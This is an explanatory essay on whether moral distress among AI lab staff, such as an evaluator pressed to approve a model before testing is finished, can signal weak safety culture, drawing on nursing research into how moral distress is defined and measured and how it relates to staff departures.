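# Moral distress among AI lab staff as a signal of safety culture

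## What is moral distress, and why might it reveal a safety problem?

Moral distress is the strain people feel when they believe they know the right thing to do at work but something stops them from doing it. Suppose an evaluator at a frontier AI lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) is testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release, such as the ability to help someone break into a hospital's computers. Some results are unclear, and the evaluator thinks the model needs two more weeks of testing. But the company has already announced the release date, and the evaluator signs off when a manager says it must be done that day.

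The concept of moral distress comes from nursing, where staff often have to carry out treatment they think is wrong. Researchers have measured it in hospitals with questionnaires since the 1990s, mostly out of concern for the staff. An AI evaluator's distress could also matter to people outside the lab, because it may mean the company is about to release a model that nobody has tested properly.

### Narrow and broad definitions

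Andrew Jameton, an American philosopher, introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. It arises, he wrote, when someone "knows the right thing to do" but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to do it. *Moral distress* (Brown and Solbakk, 2026), a review of the definitions proposed since then, lists the constraints Jameton had in mind: physicians' authority over nurses, hospital policies that require treatment to continue, and shortages of staff and time. Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, in which a person does not know which principles apply, and from moral dilemmas, in which two clear principles demand incompatible actions.

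Jameton chose the word "distress" deliberately. According to VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, he thought that talk of "dilemmas" softened the problem because it drew attention to the nurse's puzzlement and away from the institution that stood in the nurse's way. He meant moral distress to be a sign that something was wrong with the hospital. Few later writers have used the term in that sense. *The moral significance of moral distress* (Brown and Solbakk, 2026) sorts 67 papers by how they assess the experience. Of these, 39 treat it as bad because of its effects, such as pain, burnout and resignations. Only two treat it chiefly as an indicator of institutional failure, and Jameton wrote both.

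In 1993 Jameton added a distinction between initial and reactive distress. Initial distress is the frustration, anger and anxiety people feel when they run into the obstacle. Reactive distress is what they feel afterwards, when they have not acted on those first feelings. The evaluator feels initial distress in the meeting with the manager, when the release can still be changed, and reactive distress that night, after signing, when it no longer can.

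Other writers soon found the definition too narrow. Some added constraints inside the person, such as self-doubt or a habit of following orders. Others dropped the requirement that the person be constrained. Fourie (2017), in *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress?*, describes a nurse caring for a terminally ill child whose parents insist on aggressive treatment. If the nurse is sure that the treatment is wrong, the parents' decision is a constraint and Jameton's definition applies. If neither the nurse nor the parents can tell what would be right, the nurse may suffer just as much, and Fourie argues that this too is moral distress. People care about such distress largely because it tends to come from, or lead to, violations of important values, whether the person is constrained or uncertain.

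Campbell, Ulrich and Grady went further in *A Broader Understanding of Moral Distress*, presenting six kinds of distress that the traditional definition leaves out. They proposed that moral distress include any negative feeling about oneself that comes from seeing oneself as involved in something morally undesirable. In one of their cases, a psychiatrist whom no one has blocked from doing anything persuades a reluctant patient, on good evidence, to take a medicine, and the patient then dies of a deliberate overdose of it.

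By then, papers on moral distress had become hard to compare. *What is 'moral distress'?* (Morley, Ives and colleagues, 2017) found 20 key definitions in 34 papers. It suggested that three conditions are together sufficient for moral distress: a moral event, psychological distress, and a direct causal link between them. Members of the same group later interviewed 21 critical-care nurses in the United Kingdom. Some nurses described the unfairness of having to act against their judgement, while others described never being completely sure that a decision was right. *Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress* (Morley, Bradbury-Jones and Ives, 2020) argues that denying the second group the term would dismiss what those nurses know about their own experience. *Moral Distress in Clinical Ethics*, an editorial from Bioethics Today, gives a more practical reason for a broad definition: minor cases may be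 warning signs that a hospital could act on before a disaster.

Critics reply that a term this broad stops being useful. Wocial (2016) makes this objection to Campbell and colleagues' definition in *A Misunderstanding of Moral Distress*, and also disputes their example of a junior surgeon with too many complex cases who is unsure whether to keep operating or raise the matter with senior colleagues. Campbell and colleagues call this uncertainty. Wocial thinks the surgeon feels powerless and sees a personal risk in every option, which makes it an ordinary case of constraint. Similarly, an AI lab evaluator who claims to be "unsure" about a release may be afraid to object to it.

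The narrow sense is clearly more useful for finding unsafe practice. Fourie defends the broad definition but notes that distress from constraint shows that something has definitely gone wrong, provided the person's judgement is correct. Distress from uncertainty shows that someone needs to find out more. A lab would respond to distress from constraint by looking at who has the power to overrule a tester, and to distress from uncertainty with further tests or expert advice. Adding the two together would hide which response the lab needs. Fourie wants researchers to keep the two kinds separate, as do Morley and colleagues.

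Fourie's proviso is a large one. The nursing scholars Johnstone and Hutchinson, whom Brown and Solbakk discuss, object that Jameton, by writing "knows," assumes the nurse is right, which is the point in dispute. The evaluator may also be wrong and feel the same distress. Two more weeks might turn up nothing, or the manager might have agreed to a delay if asked. It is therefore safer to say that the person *believes* they know the right action, and to treat a report of distress as evidence of a disagreement about safety that somebody should check.

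### Burnout, moral injury and fear of the technology

Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of achievement after prolonged work stress, and it needs no moral cause. Suppose the manager grants the two weeks, and the evaluator then thoroughly tests one model after another, working seventy hours a week. After a year, the evaluator no longer cares how the results come out. Nobody has overruled the evaluator, so this is burnout without moral distress, although a worn-out evaluator may well miss things. The two often occur together, since moral distress can contribute to burnout. AI practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describe a mixture of the two called "ethical fatigue", which is the strain of keeping up a moral commitment in workplaces that undervalue it or only pretend to value it. Burnout and moral distress still need different remedies, because a month's holiday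 may restore an exhausted evaluator but won't provide the extra tests a model needed.

Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something one believes is seriously wrong. VanderWeele and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as moral distress and distinguish it by its persistence. If the evaluator signs, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, and two years later the evaluator is still ashamed and trusts no employer, the evaluator has a moral injury. It may reveal a good deal about how the lab worked at the time of the release, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that caused it.

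Fear of the technology is probably the hardest feeling to separate from moral distress at an AI lab. The evaluator may lie awake thinking that advanced AI could kill a great many people. If the fear is just as strong after the manager has granted the two weeks, it is about AI in general and is little evidence of how this team tests its models. The distinction is less clear when employees think their company should not build the model at all, but they cannot stop it. That fits the definition of moral distress, but people would feel it in careful and careless teams alike, so it would not help anyone tell those teams apart.

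### Safety culture, safety climate and leading indicators

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Safety Culture Policy Statement* describes a collective commitment by leaders and staff "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The NRC also expects nuclear companies to maintain workplaces where employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. AI companies now face similar expectations. ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including staff with enough independence to assess risks without bias and internal reporting channels that people use and managers answer.

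Moral distress may reveal a safety problem because it arises when safety conflicts with other goals. Almost every company favours safety when it requires no sacrifice, so a company's safety culture shows in what it does when a test would delay a launch. The evaluator faced a conflict of this kind and believed the company put the launch first. If many testers in one department report such cases, managers there may be habitually putting other goals ahead of safety, regardless of the published policy.

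Culture is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually measure safety climate by asking staff about safety priorities at a given time. Beus et al. (2019) define safety climate as employees' shared perceptions of the importance of workplace safety. A climate survey and a distress survey can give different results. The evaluator might truthfully rate the company's commitment to safety as high, because it pays for a large testing team and its executives talk about risk, yet still report distress over the order to sign.

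Some staff surveys cover neither. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety plans, scores xAI at 50% for risk culture and gives it credit for planning to survey its employees. The planned survey covers their views on future developments in AI, such as gains in capability and benchmark results, so an employee could complete it without mentioning a test that a manager had cut short.

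A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, whereas a lagging indicator, such as an accident count, changes afterward. Morrow (2009) wrote that railroads relied almost exclusively on past incident rates, and offered safety climate as a prime example of a measure that could identify unsafe conditions sooner. Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, a study of safety climate at sites that handle highly hazardous chemicals, point out that one survey can provide both kinds of indicator. Climate is a leading indicator when it is associated with later incidents and a lagging indicator when it is associated with earlier ones.

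### From production pressure to silence or departure

The case for treating distress as a signal rests on a chain of events that begins with production pressure, the push to deliver more, or sooner, than safe work allows. Pressure alone doesn't stop staff from doing what they think is right, because a manager could respond by hiring a second evaluator or moving the deadline. But when the manager shortens the testing instead, staff who think the full tests are necessary can no longer do what they think is right, and they become distressed.

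A radiologist who must read too many scans is in much the same position as an evaluator who must approve an AI model too soon. The medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck describes a survey of 126 academic radiologists at five institutions, who named pressure to perform unsafe numbers of imaging studies as one of the main sources of their moral distress. Those who worked more than 60 hours a week had more moral distress. We cannot tell from the survey whether the radiologists were right about what was unsafe.

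People in distress must then decide what to do about the obstacle, which Jameton called a second-order dilemma. The evaluator can speak up, and if a senior executive listens, the model gets its two weeks and the chain ends. But Austin's *Contemporary Healthcare Practice and the Risk of Moral Distress* notes that colleagues in some healthcare settings see an expression of moral distress as weakness or the mark of a troublemaker, and that fear of isolation keeps people quiet. Unresolved distress can linger for years, and each new episode builds on what the earlier ones left behind, a pattern known as the crescendo effect.

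Some staff who experience moral distress leave, which may relieve them but make the workplace less safe, because it removes someone who would have objected the next time. A study of Canadian health workers, *‘They’re waiting for us to break before they listen’*, cites earlier findings that moral distress raises staff turnover, and that turnover disrupts continuity of care and increases the risk of adverse events.

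Complaints and resignations leave a record, and a few resignations from AI labs have made the news, but concerns that staff keep to themselves go unrecorded. An executive who hears no objections cannot tell whether a team has none or has given up raising them. A confidential questionnaire about distress might help show which is true.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who call moral distress a warning sign may mean that it indicates unsafe conditions, that it causes mistakes, or that it appears early enough to act on. Any one of these could be true without the others.

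Austin compares rising distress to an "ethical canary", after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Distress could be a sign of unsafe practice without causing it, so a correlation between the two would be enough to support this claim. Researchers would have to compare teams and find more unsafe practice, by some independent measure, where distress is higher, and less where it is low. If distress were equally high in every team, it would not help identify the unsafe ones.

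A correlation between distress and mistakes would not be enough to show that distress causes mistakes. An evaluator who has slept badly since the last release might overlook a warning in the results for the next one because of distress, but a tight deadline could also have caused both the distress and the oversight. Researchers would need to relieve the distress while keeping the deadlines the same, and see whether errors fell. The answer matters to managers. If distress is only a sign that tests are being blocked, counselling may calm the evaluator but leave the model untested and remove the sign. If distress also causes errors, counselling would make the work somewhat safer, but the blocked tests would still not be done.

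Distress could rise after a bad release instead of warning of one. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues, found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than climate predicted injuries, perhaps because staff who have just seen a colleague hurt rate their employer lower. Even a true early sign becomes outdated. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) used a survey at a large multinational chemical manufacturer to examine how long the link between climate and incidents lasts. The evaluator wanted two weeks, but a lab that surveys its staff once a year could learn of the blocked test many months after the model's release.

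## How is moral distress measured?

Researchers usually measure moral distress by giving hospital staff a list of troubling situations and asking how often each one happens and how distressing it is. The best-known lists are based on one that the American nursing researcher Mary Corley and colleagues published in 2001. Others have since revised it twice, and a one-question alternative now exists. All of these tools rely on self-reports, and none includes an independent check on whether care was unsafe.

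### From Corley's scale to the MMD-HP

Corley's Moral Distress Scale had 32 items for intensive care nurses, each rated on a seven-point scale. One item described working with so few staff that care was inadequate, and another described carrying out a physician's orders for unnecessary tests on terminally ill patients. According to *Instruments for Detecting Moral Distress in Clinical Nurses*, a review of 16 questionnaires (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2021), Corley tested the scale on 214 nurses, whose answers fell into three groups: individual responsibility, care that was not in the patient's best interest, and deception.

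The scale later grew to 38 items. Prompahakul (2023), in *Thai Translation of the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals*, criticises that version for its length, its focus on intensive care nursing, and items that no longer matched practice. The nursing ethicist Ann Hamric and Leslie Blackhall cut it to 21 items, but their version dealt mainly with the end of life. In 2012 Hamric and others published the Moral Distress Scale–Revised, which also had 21 items but covered more causes of moral distress and suited staff outside intensive care. *The Swedish translation and cultural adaptation of the Measure of Moral Distress* describes its six parallel versions, with separate adult and paediatric versions for nurses, physicians and other staff.

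The revised scale still dealt mostly with events at the bedside. It had an item about pressure from administrators or insurers to reduce costs, but few others about how a team or a hospital was run. Respondents could also add situations that the list had missed. Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues reviewed 301 of these additions in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress* (2019). They also used the combined data from 22 earlier studies, 209 causes that had come up when distressed staff sought advice, and 14 recent publications.

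The result was the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP), a single questionnaire for all clinical professions. According to Forster, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version of the measure*, Epstein's group deleted three items, modified three, merged four into two and added eleven, for a total of 27. The new items deal with causes in the team and the wider system, such as paperwork so heavy that patient care suffers. They are probably the most useful items for finding unsafe practice, because they describe obstacles that managers could remove.

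### How the MMD-HP is scored

Respondents rate each of the 27 situations twice. They rate its frequency from 0 (never) to 4 (very frequently), and how much it distresses them from 0 (none) to 4 (to a great extent). Researchers multiply the two ratings, which gives each item a score between 0 and 16, and then add up the items. If *f* is the frequency rating and *d* the distress rating, the formula is:

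Total = (*f*₁ × *d*₁) + (*f*₂ × *d*₂) + … + (*f*₂₇ × *d*₂₇)

The highest possible total is 27 × 16, or 432. The questionnaire also has two questions about leaving a job because of moral distress, which do not count towards the total.

The items form four subscales. Pohjola, Grauman and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians*, give their sizes:

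| Subscale | Items | Range | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 8 | 0–128 | How the organisation is run, such as excessive paperwork |
| Patient | 6 | 0–96 | Clinical decisions, such as aggressive treatment that is unlikely to help |
| Team/staff | 7 | 0–112 | Threats to a person's integrity from within the team |
| Team/patient | 6 | 0–96 | Breakdowns in the team's dealings with patients and families |

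Because the subscales differ in length, researchers divide each score by the number of items in that subscale before comparing them. The Swedish dietitians in Pohjola's study had a median of 29 on the system subscale and 18 on the team/patient subscale, but the gap is smaller per item, at about 3.6 and 3.0.

Multiplying the frequency and distress ratings can give a rare, very distressing event the same score as a frequent, mildly annoying one. Suppose a lab adapts the questionnaire to include an item about approving a model before the tests are finished. One evaluator has done this once, with a model that might help criminals attack a hospital, and is still appalled. That evaluator rates the frequency 1 and the distress 4, which gives a score of 4. A colleague very often approves small updates before someone has finished a routine formatting check, and finds it mildly annoying. The colleague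 rates the frequency 4 and the distress 1, which also gives a score of 4. If the colleague's distress rating rises to 2, the score becomes 8, twice that of the evaluator who may have approved a dangerous model.

Oelhafen, Monteverde and Trachsel (2024), in *Overestimating prevalence?*, object to this equivalence. It has some merit in a hospital, where small episodes of distress can build on each other and a researcher may want to know the total burden on a nurse. But the burden on staff differs from the danger to other people. Where the feared harm is rare and very large, one event may matter more than everything else on the questionnaire, yet an event with a frequency of 1 can add at most 4 points out of 432. Totals among the German nurses in Forster's study had a standard deviation of 62, so a difference of 4 would go unnoticed, and it would change the average for a team of twenty by only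 a fifth of a point.

Situations that respondents have never met add nothing to the score. *Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP)*, an online copy of the questionnaire, instructs respondents to rate how distressed they *would* be by such situations, but the frequency is 0, so the item scores 0 whatever the answer. A team that has never skipped a safety test therefore gets the same score on that item whether everyone would be horrified to skip one or nobody would mind, although the difference matters a lot for judging the team's safety culture.

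Oelhafen and colleagues recommend measuring the frequency of events separately from the distress they cause. That would be easy with the MMD-HP, since respondents already rate both. It would not fully solve the problem, because the distress rating stops at 4 no matter how many people an event might hurt.

### The Moral Distress Thermometer

In 2012, Lucia Wocial, the critic of broad definitions, and a colleague, Weaver, published a much shorter tool called the Moral Distress Thermometer. People read a one-sentence definition of moral distress, close to Jameton's, and circle a number from 0 to 10 for how much of it they have had at work in the past two weeks, including today. The even numbers are labelled "none", "mild", "uncomfortable", "distressing", "intense" and "worst possible".

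The thermometer's short time frame helps anyone who wants an early warning. Tian, Gan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adaptation and validation of moral distress thermometer in Chinese nurses* that the most significant limitation of the longer scales is that they do not specify a period, so they mix current distress with distress accumulated over years. The thermometer also gives more weight to a single serious event. The appalled evaluator might circle 9 in the week of the release and 2 a month later, although the model is still in use. The lab could not tell from either number what had happened.

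The thermometer's scale has eleven numbers, but in practice it is coarser than that. *Moral distress thermometer* (Fischer Grönlund, Isaksson and Brännström, 2023) analysed answers from 80 Swedish hospital staff and found that they tended to choose the labelled numbers. The most common answer was 0 and the mean was 2.26.

People who score high on the thermometer also tend to score high on the questionnaires, as they should if both measure the same thing, but the agreement is limited. Wocial and Weaver gave the thermometer and Corley's scale to 529 hospital nurses and found a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation with the revised scale was 0.41 among the 182 nurses in the Chinese study. Forster and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.60, with the MMD-HP. They report it for 168 nurses, although only 147 had completed every item of the longer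 questionnaire. In the Swedish study, the thermometer correlated moderately with the MMD-HP total but not with the subscale on clinical causes.

A correlation of 0.4 means the two measures share about 16% of their variation, and 0.6 means about 36%. We should expect some disagreement, because a single question is a noisy measure and the tools cover different periods. Still, a manager looking for the most distressed people would often pick different people with the thermometer than with the questionnaire.

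A tool's purpose affects how people should handle its data. In the Chinese study, three nurses circled 10, and the researchers excluded them as outliers before calculating the average. That makes some sense if the aim is to describe a typical nurse, but in a warning system those three would be the first people to talk to.

In *A Novel Web-Based and Mobile Application to Measure Real-Time Moral Distress*, Amos, Phair and colleagues piloted an app that combines the two kinds of tool, the thermometer and the MMD-HP, so that staff can record how distressed they are and what is causing it.

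### Reliability and factor structure

The most commonly reported kind of reliability is internal consistency, which is high when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha or McDonald's omega. Both have a maximum of 1, and 0.70 is commonly treated as the lowest acceptable value. *Impact of ethical climate, moral distress, and moral sensitivity on turnover intention* reports that the revised scale had an alpha of 0.89 in its original study. Translated versions of the MMD-HP have internal consistency at least as high.

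Epstein and colleagues identified the four subscales by applying factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to answers from 653 staff at two American medical centres. Later studies tested whether the same groups fitted new data, using the comparative fit index, for which 0.90 is a common minimum. The table includes one more translation, which Fujii, Katayama and colleagues (2021) report in *Translation and validation of the Japanese version of the measure*.

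| Study | Respondents | Internal consistency | Fit of the four subscales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii and colleagues, Japan | 308 physicians and nurses | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Forster and colleagues, Germany | 187 intensive care nurses, 147 with complete answers | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Pohjola and colleagues, Sweden | 262 dietitians | 0.92 | 0.79 |

None of the three reaches 0.90. In the Japanese data, one statistical test suggested three groups of items and another suggested only one. The German data produced four groups, but not the original four. The new groups were inappropriate actions, general conditions, commitment and uncertainty, and power and hierarchy. Forster and colleagues also dropped two items about informing patients, partly because German nurses do not have that responsibility. These changes raised the fit only to 0.81, and that figure overstates the fit because they tested the new groups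 on the same answers they had used to find them.

These samples are small for a 27-item questionnaire, so the original structure may fit the data better in a larger study. For now, the subscales are more useful as a list of topics to discuss with staff than as four separate measurements. A hospital shouldn't conclude much if a team scores slightly higher on "system" than on "patient".

High internal consistency also doesn't show that a questionnaire measures moral distress. Consistency tends to rise with the number of items, and it would be high if the questionnaire consistently measured something else, such as exhaustion. Nor does it establish test-retest reliability, which is whether a person whose situation had not changed would get the same score a month later. Tian, Jin and colleagues found that researchers had not examined test-retest reliability adequately for most of the 16 questionnaires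 they reviewed. Without this information, anyone tracking a team over time cannot tell a real rise in distress from chance.

Missing answers are also a practical problem, because a total requires all 27 items and people skip more of them towards the end. Pohjola and colleagues decided against estimating the missing answers, because the items differ so much and each score is a product of two ratings, so they could not calculate a total for 26 of their 211 dietitians. Missing totals hardly matter in a large hospital, but in a team of eight evaluators, losing one or two people could change the result.

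A reliable questionnaire may still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also compare its scores with other measures. Epstein and colleagues predicted that staff who rated their hospital's ethical climate poorly would report more moral distress, and they found a correlation of –0.55 between the two scores. This is encouraging, but the same people filled in both questionnaires, and someone in a bad mood might answer both more negatively.

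The German study gives more reason for doubt, because the MMD-HP correlated 0.70 with a 12-item scale of nursing workload, higher than its correlation with the thermometer. Forster and colleagues count this as support for the questionnaire, because overwork is a plausible cause of moral distress. Some of the difference may also be because a 12-item scale is less noisy than a single question like the thermometer. But a hospital that found a high MMD-HP score on one ward could not be sure whether something was stopping the nurses from doing what they thought was right or they were simply overworked.

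### What are the scales measuring?

The bioethicists Laura Kolbe and Inmaculada de Melo-Martin argued in "Moral Distress: What Are We Measuring?" (2023) that a measure of moral distress should provide information about illegitimate constraints on staff, and that the main instruments do not. The instruments cannot show whether respondents have their facts right, whether their distress is really moral, or whether anyone should try to eliminate it.

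All three objections apply to the MMD-HP item about having to care for more patients than is safe, which ranked second among the Japanese nurses. A nurse who gives it a high score may be wrong about what number of patients is safe. The nurse may be right about the number but upset mainly because they are exhausted. Or the ward may be full because of a train crash, in which case distress is fitting even though no manager has done anything wrong.

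The objection about facts is much the same as Johnstone and Hutchinson's objection to Jameton's definition, and rewording the items would not remove it. The MMD-HP partly allows for this objection, since one item refers to tests and treatments that "I consider" unnecessary. A hospital can at least compare the nurse's answer with its staffing records, but an AI lab would find it harder to check an evaluator's belief that more testing would have found something.

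Oelhafen and colleagues develop the second objection by pointing out that many items describe two things at once, such as poor care and pressure from administrators. When a manager overrules a nurse, the nurse may be upset for the patient, insulted at being ignored, or both, and may not be able to tell which. They cite a survey of 391 Japanese psychiatric nurses in which low staffing was the only reliable predictor of burnout, while unethical conduct and violations of patients' rights did not predict it. Among 280 Swiss midwives, a sense of unequal power was the strongest predictor of lasting problems such as poor sleep, and moral conflict was not a relevant factor. Oelhafen and colleagues acknowledge that these studies have the same measurement problems, so the findings do not settle the matter.

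This objection weakens the scales more as measures of moral distress than as signs of danger, because a ward with too few nurses is dangerous whether or not their distress is moral. Overwork would be a less useful sign of danger at an AI lab, where people can work very long hours on tests that nobody is blocking.

In *Measuring moral distress and moral injury*, Houle, Ein and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 scales and found that most mix exposure to troubling events with the effects of those events. Only three measure exposure alone, and seven measure effects alone. They recommend using most moral distress scales only to assess exposure. This limitation matters little for finding unsafe practice, because how often something blocks a safety test is more informative than how bad people feel about it.

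The third objection matters mainly to hospitals that want to lower their scores. Someone who uses distress as a warning has no reason to want it at zero while its cause remains.

One published reply, *Measuring Moral Distress* (2023), agrees that the existing tools have shortcomings and proposes to improve them by educating clinicians. Staff who understood the term better might be less likely to report ordinary overwork as moral distress. But this education would not show them whether their beliefs about a particular patient were right, and it could make scores hard to compare over time. If reported distress rose after a training course, conditions might have worsened, or staff might have started calling an existing complaint moral distress.

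Researchers have also used the scales with definitions of moral distress that they do not fit. Corley's items assume that something is preventing the nurse from acting, but Morley and colleagues describe a study that used a modified version of her scale while saying that moral distress occurs during moral dilemmas. In *Instruments to assess moral distress among healthcare workers*, a review that predates the critique, Giannetta (2020) judged Corley's family of scales the most useful available.

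A newer questionnaire avoids some of these problems by leaving out the clinical situations. The Moral Distress-Appraisal Scale has eight statements, such as "I am kept from working ethically", which people rate from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). Four of the statements are positive, so researchers reverse those ratings before averaging. *Moral distress among healthcare professionals* (Maffoni, Borghi and Lamiani, 2026) tested an Italian version on 205 people who cared for patients with cancer or chronic diseases. Scores on this version correlated at 0.42 with the revised scale and 0.37 with burnout.

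Because the statements do not mention patients, people in other kinds of work could answer them, although Maffoni and colleagues caution that researchers still need to test the scale outside healthcare. None of the eight statements mentions distress either, so strictly speaking the scale measures perceived constraint. It also does not show what was blocked, and it is no better than the older scales at showing whether the respondent was right.

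### Is there a score that should cause alarm?

No scale described here appears to have a cut-off that researchers have validated against unsafe care. *Missed nursing care and its causes and effects on moral distress*, a study of neonatal intensive care nurses, states that the revised scale has no cut-off. Some researchers have made up their own cut-offs. *The relationship between teamwork and moral distress among NICU nurses* used an 18-item Iranian version with a maximum of 288 and simply divided the range into thirds, counting scores up to 96 as low, up to 192 as moderate and anything above that as high.

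Dividing the range into thirds is misleading when item scores are products of two ratings. Someone who gave every item on the MMD-HP the middle rating for both frequency and distress would score 27 × 2 × 2 = 108, a quarter of the maximum. Equal thirds would label any score up to 144 "low", including the average of 107 among German intensive care nurses in Forster's study.

Other thresholds are just as weakly justified. *Moral distress among acute mental health nurses* describes a version for psychiatric nurses on which an average above 3, the midpoint of the scale, counts as problematic. *Mental burden and moral distress among oncologists and oncology nurses in Germany* treats a score of 5 or more on the thermometer as high, a cutoff taken from a similar thermometer for distress in cancer patients.

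A single threshold would also have to work for groups whose usual scores differ widely. Average MMD-HP totals were about 68 in a mixed group of Swedish hospital staff, 98 in Japan and 129 in Spain. The studies covered different professions and departments, so the differences may have little to do with the countries. A threshold of 100 would flag the average Spanish respondent but not the average Swedish one, although there is no evidence that the Spanish patients were in more danger.

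To validate a cut-off, researchers would need an independent assessment of which units were unsafe, such as an audit of errors. They could then calculate each cut-off's sensitivity (the share of unsafe units it flags) and specificity (the share of safe units it does not flag). A lower cut-off would flag more of the unsafe units but also more of the safe ones. The right balance would depend on how much harm could result from missing an unsafe unit.

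Without a cut-off, a team can still compare its scores with earlier ones, but it needs to know how large a change is meaningful. *Reducing moral distress through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a study of a weekly conference for neonatal staff, cites earlier work in which nurses who had considered leaving differed by one point on the thermometer from those who had left. Because this finding compares two groups of people, it does not show that a one-point rise within the same team means anything has gone wrong.

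## Does moral distress predict departures and errors in hospitals?

Hospital staff with more moral distress are more likely to say they are thinking about leaving, but few researchers have tracked whether they do leave. The evidence on errors is weaker still. The one comparison of moral distress with recorded errors discussed here covered 13 intensive care units and generally found no association.

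### Thinking about leaving

Most studies measure distress and ask about leaving in the same survey. The MMD-HP's two questions about leaving because of moral distress are whether respondents have ever left or considered leaving a position and whether they are considering leaving now.

In Japan, Fujii and colleagues found a mean moral distress score of 120 among physicians and nurses who had considered leaving in the past, against 84 among those who had not. For current intentions to leave, the means were 113 and 96, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). Calculating back from the p-value gives a plausible range of about zero to 36 points for the true difference. The upper end equals the gap for past intentions, so the result leaves open whether distress is related to current intentions.

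We might expect a larger gap for the past anyway, because the MMD-HP sets no time limit. A nurse with twenty years' experience has had more time than a newcomer both to encounter troubling situations and to think about resigning. Fujii and colleagues did find slightly higher scores among more experienced staff.

Three other studies found clear differences for current intentions to leave. Girela-López, Beltran-Aroca and colleagues (2022), in *Study of the Psychometric Properties of the Spanish Version of the Measure*, surveyed doctors and nurses in the Andalusian public health service. Chen, Lillemoe and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons Specialized in Oncology Care*, surveyed cancer surgeons at a hospital in Texas. The third is Pohjola and colleagues' study of Swedish dietitians.

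| Study | Respondents | Score if considering leaving now | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii and colleagues | 308 physicians and nurses | 113 (mean) | 96 (mean) |
| Girela-López and colleagues | 575 doctors and nurses, 102 considering leaving | 177 (mean) | 118 (mean) |
| Pohjola and colleagues | 183 dietitians, 34 considering leaving | 120 (median) | 62 (median) |
| Chen and colleagues | 45 surgeons, 4 considering leaving | 182 (median) | 59 (median) |

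The gap is widest among the surgeons, but their result deserves the least weight because only 45 of the 233 surgeons answered and the higher figure comes from four people. The sample was also too small for Chen and colleagues to adjust for other differences between the surgeons.

Pohjola and colleagues found that each extra point on the MMD-HP multiplied the odds that a dietitian was considering leaving by 1.016, and adjusting for workplace, experience and education did not change the figure. The scale runs to 432, so one point is a very small difference. Over the 58 points between the two medians, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.5.

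Even so, the score would not be much use for picking out individuals, because most of the dietitians who scored above 98 were not considering leaving. About a quarter of those not considering leaving scored that high (roughly 37 people), as did between half and three quarters of those who were considering it (17 to 25 people).

Part of the difference in these surveys may also come from the wording. The Japanese, Spanish and Texan questions were about leaving *because of moral distress*. Nurses who want to leave over pay should answer no, and those with no moral distress can hardly answer yes, so the wording itself creates some link between the answers and the distress score.

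A general scale of turnover intention avoids this problem, and studies that use one still find a moderate link with moral distress. *Moral Distress and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia* reports a correlation of 0.33. Moral distress, sex, nationality, experience, education and department together explained 15% of the variation in how much the nurses wanted to leave.

Burnout does not fully explain the link between moral distress and the intention to leave. *Exposure to moral stressors and associated outcomes in healthcare* analysed data from 1,204 Canadian health workers and found that moral distress and burnout each predicted the intention to leave when the analysis included both, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.83 for distress and 1.59 for burnout.

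### Which distress, and how much is ethical climate?

Some causes of distress are more closely tied to leaving than others. *Correlates of turnover intention among nursing staff in the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 79 intensive care nurses in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. Distress from system-level causes differed between nurses who intended to leave and those who did not, but distress from patients or the team did not. In a hospital in Williamsburg, Virginia, nurses who saw problems in their work environment had about nine times the odds of intending to leave. That estimate is very imprecise because it is based on 129 nurses, and the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 26.

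The study of 123 Korean haemodialysis nurses, *Impact of ethical climate, moral distress, and moral sensitivity on turnover intention*, found a similar pattern. Turnover intention correlated at 0.53 with distress over physicians' practice but only at 0.27 with distress over futile care, meaning treatment that cannot help the patient. Nurses can get away from an overbearing physician or a badly run ward by leaving, but they may see futile care as a sad part of the job that would be much the same in another hospital.

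The same study also measured ethical climate, which is how staff see their hospital's handling of ethical matters. Climate correlated with turnover intention at –0.55, slightly more strongly than moral distress did at 0.46, though with so few nurses the difference could be due to chance. Climate questions still indicate who wants to leave at least as well as moral distress questions do, and they are easier to answer because staff don't have to recall and rate 27 troubling situations. The nurses' views of the hospital, the physicians and the managers were all more strongly related to turnover intention than their views of their peers.

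Moral sensitivity, or how alert a person is to ethical issues, had almost no correlation with intention to leave (0.01). This counts against one sceptical explanation, that more scrupulous nurses both report more distress and want to leave more often.

### From intention to departure

People who think about resigning often stay because they need the money, like their colleagues or can't find anything better. Departures also rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with ethics. *Stressful work environments increase nurse turnover*, a summary from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, reports that the share of American nurses who said they had left their main job rose from about 13% in the 2018 survey to 24% in the 2022 survey. The drivers were stressful work environments, burnout and inadequate staffing. A hospital whose departures doubled over those years might just have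 been following the national trend.

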